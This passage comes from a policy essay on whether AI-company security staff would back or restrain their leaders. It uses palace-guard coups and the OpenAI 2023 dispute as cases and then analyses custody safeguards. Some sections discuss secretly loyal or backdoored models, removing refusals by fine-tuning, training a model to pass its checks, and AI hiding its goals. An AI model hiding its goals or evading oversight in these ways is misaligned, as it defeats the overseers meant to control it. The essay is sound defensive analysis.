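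These findings come from conventional military coups, mostly in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has. De Bruin has said she would now be more explicit about what they imply for other attempts to take or keep power. The findings apply even less directly to an AI company, where an audit team that opposed the access team would have no guns or barracks. The finding that transfers best is probably that soldiers resist because they expect to lose their positions if the other side wins.

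### Niger and Gabon, 2023

Presidential guards seem to protect leaders from the rest of the army. In *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, Matthews (2025) studied coups between 1950 and 2017 and found that they succeed more often when the plotters capture the leader. Capture is less likely when the leader has already created a presidential guard as a counterweight. But if the guard itself leads the coup, it may already be holding the leader.

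On 26 July 2023, soldiers of Niger's presidential guard shut President Mohamed Bazoum inside his residence. Their commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, had led the guard since 2011. In March 2021, two days before Bazoum's inauguration, the same guard had fought off an attempted coup. By 2023, Bazoum was reportedly about to replace Tchiani, which would have left him with much less to gain from staying loyal.

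The president's office first said that the army was ready to attack the guards if they didn't back down. The next day the army's command announced that it supported the takeover, because it wanted to avoid a deadly confrontation between the country's forces. This fits Singh's account closely, since the guard didn't have to defeat the army if the army would rather accept a new ruler than fight. Neighbouring states threatened to restore Bazoum by force but never did.

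In Gabon, General Brice Oligui Nguema, the commander of the Republican Guard, took power on 30 August 2023. The election authority had just announced that President Ali Bongo had won a third term, a result the opposition disputed. Officers from the guard, the army and the police then appeared together on television, annulled the election and dissolved the state's institutions. Their joint appearance gave other units good reason to think that resistance was pointless. Crowds celebrated in the streets, and no force defended Bongo.

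Coups were unusually common in Africa at the time. The Egmont Institute's *Security Force Assistance, Social Networks, Coups, and the Re-Ordering of Power Relations* counts 16 attempts and nine successes there between 2020 and 2024. Tchiani and Oligui Nguema each had armed men around the president and could take his office. An AI company's access team has something like the first advantage, but its members could not take over their leaders' positions.

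### Burkina Faso, 2015

Burkina Faso's Regiment of Presidential Security had about 1,300 men and better equipment than the rest of the army. It had served Blaise Compaoré, the long-time president whom a popular uprising drove out in 2014. On 14 September 2015 an official commission recommended disbanding the regiment. Two days later its soldiers burst into a cabinet meeting and detained the interim president, Michel Kafando, and his prime minister. General Gilbert Diendéré, Compaoré's former chief aide, became head of a new junta.

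The guards had captured the leader and controlled the capital, but protesters set up barricades against the coup and trade unions called a strike. On 21 September army units from several provincial garrisons marched on the capital and demanded that the regiment disarm. Kafando returned to office on 23 September, and the government dissolved the regiment two days later.

The regiment faced disbandment whether it acted or not, so staying loyal was worth little, and its members may have felt they had little to lose. They seem to have overestimated *p*. Niger's guard took a similar risk eight years later and won because the army gave way. The two coups began in much the same way, but their outcomes differed because of what everyone outside the guard did over the next few days.

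### Seoul, January 2025

South Korea's Presidential Security Service faced a different choice. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly voted it down within hours. On 14 December the Assembly impeached him, which suspended his powers until the Constitutional Court decided whether to remove him. He stayed in the presidential residence, guarded by the service. Investigators then obtained a court warrant for his arrest.

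When the investigators arrived on 3 January 2025, about 200 guards and soldiers linked arms behind parked buses and blocked the way. The investigators gave up after about five and a half hours. They asked Choi Sang-mok, the acting president, to order the security service to cooperate, but he did not. This left the guards with instructions from their commanders that conflicted with a court's warrant.

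On 15 January the investigators came back with a much larger police force. Officers used ladders to climb over the barricades, most of the guards stayed out of the way, and the investigators arrested Yoon that morning.

In the 12 days between the two attempts, the head of the security service resigned and went in for police questioning. Investigators warned the guards that anyone who obstructed the warrant could be prosecuted and lose their pension, and promised that those who refused an unlawful order to block it would not suffer for refusing. Some guards reportedly criticised the deputy chief for insisting on resistance. Guards now risked more by obeying him and less by standing aside, and each had more reason to expect that colleagues would stand aside too. The police also brought so many officers to the second attempt that resistance would probably have failed anyway, so the case doesn't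 show which of these changes mattered most.

The guards delayed the arrest by 12 days but did not decide who governed. Yoon had already lost his powers, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April. Still, the guards' behaviour is a closer parallel than a coup to what might happen at an AI company. They had legal duties, pensions and lawyers, and they had to decide whose orders to follow. On 3 January they obeyed the people with direct authority over their careers.

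### OpenAI, November 2023

The nearest corporate case is the dismissal of Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive on 17 November 2023. By 20 November, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal, was one of the signers. Altman and the company reached an agreement on his return on the night of 21 November.

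The letter was unusually safe to sign. Microsoft had said it would have jobs for all the employees, so *L* was close to zero. With *V* at 100 and *w* at 10, an employee who risks nothing will join if the chance of success is above 10%. Staying loyal to the board was also becoming less valuable, because the company might have collapsed, and employees had been expecting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

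Signing in public solved the coordination problem. The letter had about 500 names when news of it first appeared, and each new name made it safer for the next person to sign. By the end, it may have been more awkward to refuse than to sign. More people therefore signed than would have acted alone, and perhaps more than felt strongly about Altman.

On 19 November, Altman posted a photograph of himself in the company's office wearing a guest badge. This suggests that the staff who controlled entry treated him as a visitor, in line with the board's decision. More than 90% of employees signed the letter, so many security staff may have signed it too, but they would have been threatening only to resign, as any employee could. Nobody has reported that security staff refused to cut off Altman's access or tried to lock out the interim chief executives whom the board appointed.

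The access team apparently obeyed the board throughout, and the board still lost. Its control of badges and accounts did not help it against employees who were ready to leave and a large investor willing to hire them. This is the best evidence available that security staff would not decide such a dispute, but it is only one case. The dispute was also short, the people involved wanted to preserve the company, and nobody is known to have tried to copy the weights or withhold the keys.

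### Scarce researchers and replaceable guards

OpenAI's researchers had leverage because the company could not easily replace them. Brookings' *Researchers United*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, quotes a technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a leading model. The number has grown since, but star researchers could still earn $5 million or more a year. The essay notes that AI company employees have opposed military contracts, asked the US financial regulator to investigate their employer and written open letters about whistleblowing. It may overstate the influence of the people its author wants to encourage, and it concedes that possibly no single employee can stop a model's release.

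Physical guards are at the other extreme because they are easy to replace. A contractor can send someone else for the next shift, so a guard gains little leverage by threatening to resign. Administrators who manage accounts and keys fall in between, because many people have their general skills but few know how a particular company has arranged its systems.

Researchers exert pressure by withdrawing their labour, which takes weeks or months to do serious damage and works only if many of them take part. Two or three access administrators could block their leaders within minutes. Researchers can therefore organise in public, where numbers help them, but administrators planning a block would have reason to organise in secret, since a public threat would give the company time to remove their permissions.

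Good job prospects elsewhere can make security staff either more or less likely to resist their leaders. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models a subordinate who chooses how loyal to be, and whose choice determines the dictator's chance of survival. A subordinate who can find another good job has less to fear from the dictator's fall. At an AI company, such a person can more easily refuse an improper order, but may also resign instead of staying to resist. Someone with few prospects will usually obey to keep the job, unless the job is about to disappear, as it was for Burkina Faso's regiment.

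American labour law treats guards as employees whose loyalties may be divided. Since 1947, it has barred the National Labor Relations Board from certifying a union to represent guards if the union also admits other employees. Congress was concerned that guards might have to protect an employer's property during a strike by members of their own union. An employer can still choose to recognise a mixed union. The restriction covers people who enforce rules to protect property or safety, so it is less certain whether it covers a system administrator who protects model weights.

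### What evidence would settle the question

There seems to be no public report of security staff at an AI company acting together against their leaders, but companies rarely publish such incidents and the occasion seldom arises. Better evidence would start with how many people could block the system or open it to someone else, who employs them, and what they would lose if they backed the wrong side. Joint action would be much harder if 30 people had these permissions and most worked for an outside contractor than if only three colleagues in one office had them.

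An anonymous survey could measure these expectations by describing a specific dispute and asking staff what they would do and what they think their colleagues would do. Researchers would also ask executives to predict the answers. If 70% of administrators said they would refuse to give a chief executive unmonitored access, but expected only 20% of their colleagues to refuse, many of them might comply in a real dispute. Publishing the survey could change that outcome. If executives predicted that almost everyone would obey, they would make the same kind of mistake as the leader who thought his guard saw only a 30% chance.

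People often overestimate how bravely they would behave, so records of past conduct would be more persuasive than what staff say they would do. A company could count how often staff had refused or questioned a senior executive's request for access, whether they consulted one another first, and what happened to them afterwards. It could also run unannounced exercises in which administrators receive conflicting orders, with some teams allowed to talk among themselves and others not. If the teams that could talk nearly always settled on the same side, Singh's account would apply to AI companies too. If administrators mostly waited for the company's lawyers whether or not they could talk, there would be little support for either the fear that security staff will choose leaders or the hope that they will restrain them.

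Some of the evidence may already exist in OpenAI's access logs for 17 to 22 November 2023. If the company kept them, they would show who changed which accounts and how long each change took. Interviews with the administrators could establish whose orders they followed and whether anyone hesitated.

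## Whether safeguards can limit both guards and leaders

A company has to choose its safeguards without knowing whether its security staff would ever act together, and a rule that protects it from its leaders can leave it more exposed to its staff. If a chief executive needs two administrators to open an account, he can't secretly give himself access to the strongest model, but the administrators can refuse any account he asks for. If he can replace them overnight, they can't use that power to extract concessions from the company, but they also can't stop him from getting access to the model.

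People who fear guards and people who fear leaders tend to recommend opposite rules, and each group can fairly object that the other's rules make someone too powerful. Giving the guards' work to AI systems or a government agency doesn't remove the choice between these rules, because someone still has to instruct the AI or control the agency's access. People disagree about whether safeguards can limit both guards and leaders at once, or whether someone always has final authority.

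### Five custodians

Suppose five custodians control access to a system and each independently has a 10% chance of being corruptible. If three must approve access, a plot to seize the system needs three corruptible custodians. The chance that exactly three are corruptible is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%, and adding the chances of four and five brings it to 0.86%. A plot to block access also needs three, because the remaining two can't approve access on their own.

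| Approvals needed | Chance that enough are corrupt to seize access | Chance that enough are corrupt to block it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Raising the threshold from three to four lowers the risk of seizure by 0.81 percentage points and raises the risk of a block by 7.29 points. The change is worthwhile only if a seizure would do more than nine times as much harm as a block. With the strongest models, a seizure may well be that much worse, since a block is usually easier to undo.

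These figures assume that nobody can influence all five custodians. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that one superior can direct them all, perhaps because he sets their pay and they believe what he tells them. The risk of seizure under the three-approval rule then rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%. Requiring four or even five approvals reduces it only to about 5%, because the extra approvals come from people in the same department, whom the same superior can direct.

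Custodians with different employers help more. If three approvals are required and the superior can direct only two of the five custodians, he still needs one of the other three to be corruptible, which has a 27% chance. The risk of seizure then falls to about 2.2%. Requiring four approvals lowers it to about 0.2%, but the superior could then block access using only his own two people, and the total risk of a block rises to 12.7%. A real company wouldn't know any of these probabilities, so the example is useful mainly for comparing rules.

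### Limits on what anyone can do alone

The AI Futures Project would apply least privilege to the chief executive, giving him only the access his job requires. He has to decide what the company does, but he rarely needs an account that can switch off logs. This rule limits his power but increases the administrators' power, because he depends on them for every exception. A company could limit both him and the administrators by letting the board replace an administrator without letting any board member use the administrator's account.

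The rule has to be in place early. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a government committee eventually takes away the chief executive's special access, but by then the company's models are secretly loyal to him. The group therefore wants tamper-proof oversight of every employee before AI systems become able to hide their goals. Ideally, no single person or AI system would understand all the monitoring. The monitoring would then be harder to disable, but also harder to repair.

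Forethought is especially concerned about guardrail-free models, which don't refuse harmful requests. Companies use them for testing, but a leader could use one to plan a takeover. Forethought suggests allowing access only through a system that records each use, or only with several people's permission. A company could also create such a model for one test and then delete it, or not make one.

These rules restrain both leaders and staff, but anyone who can fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples) may be able to remove its refusals, and researchers fine-tune models all the time. Forethought says this needs more research. It suggests logging all fine-tuning and automatically testing models afterwards, though someone might design the training so that the model passes the test.

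Forethought would also give each stage of development to a different team. One team might write the document that describes how a model should behave, a second might write the code that turns such documents into training examples, and a third might train the model. Someone on only one team would find it much harder to give the model a secret loyalty. This restrains researchers and security staff more than it restrains a chief executive, who can give orders to every team. It restrains a chief executive only if the teams check one another's work and at least one would refuse to pass suspicious work. Forethought wants different human teams to control the stages even after AI does most of the research.

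*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) addresses companies' internal use of models before or instead of release. It proposes tiers of access based on need, with a dedicated board and a separate team to supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the rules. A chief executive would then have to get past both bodies. But if he appointed the members of both, they would resemble the five custodians who share one superior.

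### Fingerprints and logs

A fingerprint of a model's weights is a short string of characters calculated from all of them. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and with a good method nobody can practically alter the weights and still get the original string. Forethought suggests taking the fingerprint immediately after training, storing it in several safe places and checking the model against it regularly.

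Fingerprinting a model is one of the few proposals that restrain both guards and leaders without giving anyone much new power. A person who holds the fingerprint can't run the model, block it or learn anything useful about it, but can show that someone has changed it. A company could give copies of the fingerprint to its board, its cloud operator and a rival's auditor at almost no cost. A fingerprint doesn't reveal whether someone has copied the model. It also wouldn't expose a secret loyalty built into the model before the fingerprint was taken, because later checks would only confirm that the model hadn't changed since then.

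Logs can reveal copying and improper use, but they also give power to whoever reads them. A security team that can read every executive's questions to a model might learn about a planned dismissal or merger. A chief executive who can read the security team's logs can find out who is investigating him. One solution is to send executives' logs to a board committee as well as the security team, and to keep a copy that neither the executives nor the security team can alter. The committee would need members with enough technical knowledge to understand the logs.

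### Vetting, rotation and dissent

Vetting reduces the chance that any one custodian is corruptible. If it cut that chance from 10% to 5%, the risk of seizure under the three-approval rule would fall from 0.86% to 0.12%. But with a 5% chance that one superior directs everyone, the total risk would still be about 5.1%. A leader who controls the vetting could even use it to select people loyal to him.

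Rotation makes it harder for custodians to form lasting alliances, but whoever draws up the roster could put friendly people on duty together. Drawing names by lot would prevent this, though frequent draws can help patient conspirators. Suppose a company draws five people at a time from a qualified pool of 20 that includes three conspirators. Each draw has about a 0.9% chance of putting all three on duty together. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is 37% with weekly draws and 3.5% with quarterly draws. Frequent rotation also requires more people to learn the company's most sensitive procedures, which they could then misuse.

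Staff who stay in their posts need a safe way to object. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines a project under the US government's direct control to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. She takes no position on whether the government should start one. She wants the project to have a dissent channel that settles disagreements, unlike some agencies' channels, which mainly inform leaders of them.

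Her model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews employees' technical objections, ideally with no one from the objector's chain of command. A surrogate could present the case to keep the objector anonymous, and the objector could appeal. This process restrains leaders, but it also restrains staff, because an administrator who refuses an order has to persuade people outside the team. An AI company would have difficulty preserving anonymity if only three administrators had received the disputed order.

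Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff immediately halt a training run if they suspected extreme and imminent danger. Toyota's factory workers can similarly pull a cord to stop the production line. Staff might have to justify the halt to internal overseers within an hour, and the board would decide if nobody below it could settle the matter. She acknowledges that someone could use the power for sabotage, and offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause. Even the stronger version would let staff block the project only briefly, and would not let them operate the model.

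Her design has a weak point, though, because one designated person would carry out every pause. Even a president's order to stop training would go through that person, since the data centre would have no outside connection for a remote switch. If that person refused, training would continue until someone replaced them. The post could rotate among senior staff, but it should probably also have a deputy who reports to someone else.

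### Outside auditors and shared access

Auditors can restrain both leaders and staff because neither group can dismiss them as easily as it could dismiss an employee. Forethought wants auditors to have access to a model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code and records behind it, since tests from outside may miss a secret loyalty. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for a government project. Existing inspectors general can demand agency records and take reports from whistleblowers.

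An auditor with that much access would know the company's secrets and might be able to delay a release. If the company needed the auditor's approval, the auditor would become another guard. It would be safer to deny auditors a veto but let them report problems to several bodies, to use more than one auditing firm, and to set a deadline for each review. Companies that paid for their own audits could still choose lenient auditors, so someone else should approve the choice.

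Sharing access goes further by making control of any one copy of a model less valuable. Forethought proposes letting employees and auditors use AI that can do AI research, so that nobody could create secret loyalties too sophisticated for others to detect. It also proposes giving the people who protect critical systems the first access to AI that can break into computers. Within an AI company, those people should not include executives or anyone else well placed to build a secret loyalty into a model.

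Sharing access among several institutions weakens both a leader who wants sole use of a system and a guard who wants to sell him that sole use, but it also raises the risk of theft. If each institution with a copy has a 3% chance of having it stolen in a year, five institutions have a 14% chance that at least one copy will be stolen. Institutions can often use a model on the developer's machines without receiving a copy, which avoids most of that risk but lets the developer's access team cut them off. Institutions could instead share control by each holding part of the key needed to start the system. This would protect against seizure, but the number of parts required would create the same trade-off as the number of approvals.

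### Whose orders count

None of these proposals covers what a custodian should do when two people each claim to be in charge. The history of palace guards suggests such guidance matters more than most technical safeguards. A company could write rules for the disputes it is most likely to face, as the papacy has for the Swiss Guard.

If a board dismisses its chief executive, the access team might act only on a written notice from a named officer, such as the company secretary. An outside lawyer would first confirm the notice by calling a number already on file. The team would then remove the chief executive's special permissions but delete nothing. This would stop an administrator from acting on a rumour and the chief executive from persuading the team that the vote didn't count.

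If the board splits and both sides claim to control it, the rules could impose the same freeze on human custodians as on an AI access system until a named arbitrator or a court decides who is in charge. The freeze should also stop anyone from destroying keys or dismissing a custodian. Customers could keep using released models, but both factions should lose access to unreleased ones, so that neither benefits from having started with more access.

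Courts already do something similar. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where a specialised business court can decide who validly holds a company's offices. While the case is pending, a judge can order the people in control to conduct only routine business. But even an urgent case can take weeks, so a company's own rules would have to cover the first hours, before a judge issues an order.

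Leaders or guards could abuse a freeze. A chief executive facing a legitimate dismissal might invent a dispute to gain time, or a security officer might announce one to stop an investigation. The freeze should therefore require a formal claim from more than one director, and should end after perhaps three days unless the arbitrator extends it. The rules would also need to let staff act in emergencies, such as an attack on the system, and require a record of what they did.

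Staff who receive a government order would need to know which official signed it, under which law, and exactly what it requires, and the company's chief lawyer should normally confirm all of this. If the order is to shut a system down, staff could comply quickly and argue later, since a shutdown is reversible. But they should wait for a court before handing over the weights, wherever the law allows, because that can't be undone. A secret order may forbid staff to tell most of the board, so the company should already have named a director with a security clearance who can be told about it.

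It is unclear whether any leading developer has published rules like these. A company may have private ones, but secret rules would lose much of their value, because a claimant has less reason to try if he knows beforehand that the access team will ignore him. Hastings-Woodhouse advises a government project to prepare for an internal coup, possibly with emergency shutdowns or military intervention, but she doesn't explain how the people responding would decide which side was carrying out the coup.

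### Promises and legal duties in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, is unusually direct about the danger from leaders. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use them to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls on employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" such recommendations unilaterally.

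Anthropic has a more modest plan for itself. It intends to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to look for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders". It describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments. If the security department alone controlled the logs, the plan would restrain everyone the department watched, but it would also give the department more power.

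Anthropic's position on insiders has changed several times. Its public record of revisions (Anthropic, 2026) includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 for multi-party authorization and temporary access to weights. In May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its main security standard had to withstand. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, it promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking full outside review of its risk reports, as thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Two months later it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect some of the company's directors, the power to request such a review and approve the reviewers.

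Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends security levels from RAND's scale, rising to about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Those levels don't address chief executives who use their own authority. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group advises on safeguards, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. The board's power limits the leaders as long as everyone agrees who sits on the board.

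Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies host embedded outside evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to doing so and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. An evaluator who works in the building might notice that a chief executive had asked for unusual access. But evaluators will need badges and accounts, which the company's own staff can cancel unless the agreement protects the evaluators' access.

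Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord at the end of September. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Under the main terms quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to "empower an internal team" to check that these controls work. They also agreed to use an independent external auditor or evaluator and to "designate an independent committee of the board of directors" to receive reports from all of them.

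The board committee matters most for custody because it gives security staff someone other than the chief executive to report to. It would be less useful if the board were divided. The controls mainly concern what models do, such as hacking, and the quoted terms do not limit an executive's access. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes the commitments as voluntary and reports that Trump called the approach "self-policing". The signers did accept that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

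State laws impose actual duties, though mainly to publish and report.

| Measure | What the company must do or has promised | Consequence of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's controls on chief executives | Recommended to the whole industry | Public criticism |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI | Public criticism |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Public and political pressure |
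| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; give staff who manage serious risks an anonymous internal reporting channel | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

California's law is the most useful of these to security staff. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. They must also regularly share employees' anonymous reports with their officers and directors, but need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it, which partly avoids the problem of reporting a leader to himself. However, the law doesn't require multi-party authorisation, and a transfer that the chief executive has authorised may not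 count as unauthorised.

Illinois's audit law, SB 315, addresses a different weakness, since an auditor can check whether a company's staff follow its published framework. Its value for custody depends largely on whether auditors must test which safeguards senior executives can bypass, or only check that the documents are in order. A fine of a few million dollars would do little to deter someone trying to take control of a company worth hundreds of billions.

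### What the safeguards cost

The most obvious drawback is slower work. If staff make 200 sensitive requests a day and three people each spend five minutes on every request, approvals take 50 hours of work a day. Researchers who have to wait may look for shortcuts, as Feaver found nuclear crews did. Forethought accepts that many of its proposals would reduce productivity, but says companies should look for versions that cause little delay. Logging also creates legal risk. A court can order a company to hand over its records, so the company's lawyers may prefer to keep fewer of them.

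Closer monitoring also leads to wrongful suspicion. Suppose that two of a company's 2,000 employees are dangerous, and that a monitoring system flags 90% of dangerous employees and 1% of innocent ones. It would flag about two dangerous people and 20 innocent ones, so about eleven in twelve suspects would be innocent. Some may lose their access or their jobs, and foreign-born staff may come under more than their share of suspicion. A leader could also use an investigation to remove someone who had refused him. To prevent this, the company could require someone outside the security department to approve any suspension of a custodian and review it within days.

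Outside oversight also has limits. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority of her project's board to approve decisions that might be irreversible. If the board had five members and four had to agree, any two could stop the project, as two custodians can under a four-approval rule. She tries to limit the board's power by confining it to technical safety and leaving strategy to others, but admits that nobody can separate the two perfectly.

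The most serious objection is that a determined leader can remove the rules. Anthropic had committed to keeping risks from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. By July it had issued five versions of its policy that year. Anthropic made the changes publicly and explained them, but they show how easily a company can revise a voluntary rule.

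Legal protection can fail too. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors. In June 2025 Trump removed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission's appointment process is one of Hastings-Woodhouse's models for her board. A president who wanted to control a central AI project could try to dismiss its overseers too.

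Forethought replies that a government can't change its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement, and that people who benefit from shared information or authority will resist losing it. It adds that a leader will find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that barely slows anyone down. More importantly, Forethought thinks many leaders would be opportunists who might never consider seizing power unless they found they could do it easily. A rule may therefore prevent an attempt even if a chief executive could abolish it with a month's effort. This last reply is persuasive for someone who collects access gradually, but much less so for someone who has already decided to seize power.

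Forethought also argues that leaders have a common interest in strong rules, since none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. That interest is strongest before one company or government gets far ahead. The AI Futures Project is fairly optimistic for a different reason. It thinks a concerned government could stop insiders from making AI systems loyal to the insiders, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI systems from developing bad goals of their own. But this depends on the government not wanting such loyalty for itself. Forethought suggests that a central project could require the legislature's approval to appoint or remove top officials.

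### Tests of a safeguard

Forethought recommends that a designated team try to get unauthorised access to a model without guardrails and to build a secret loyalty into a model, under conditions as realistic as possible. A company would need to run this exercise twice to test whether a safeguard limits both leaders and guards, because one that stopped only one group would leave the danger with the other. In one version, the attackers would have a chief executive's permissions and authority over staff. In the other, they would be three administrators working together against the chief executive.

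The company should record how far each group got, how long it took anyone to notice and how much ordinary work the safeguard delayed. Some of the staff who receive improper requests shouldn't know about the exercise, because people who know would probably refuse more often than usual. The testers should also make some legitimate requests that look odd, because otherwise a safeguard that blocks everything would seem perfect.

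Tests are better at finding a broken safeguard than at proving that one works. If attackers failed in all 20 attempts, their true chance of success could still be nearly 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 failures in a row, and real attackers might think of methods that the testers hadn't. A company could learn more by changing one condition at a time, for example by comparing three approvers from one department with three from different employers.

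The company should separately rehearse its rules for a disputed succession, using scenarios such as a forged notice of dismissal, an arbitrator who doesn't answer the phone and a government order that may be genuine. It could also ask its lawyers to find the fastest way for a chief executive with a friendly board to abolish the rules. If the chief executive could do so in an afternoon without telling anyone outside the company, the company would have reason to require several weeks' public notice before any change to the rules took effect.
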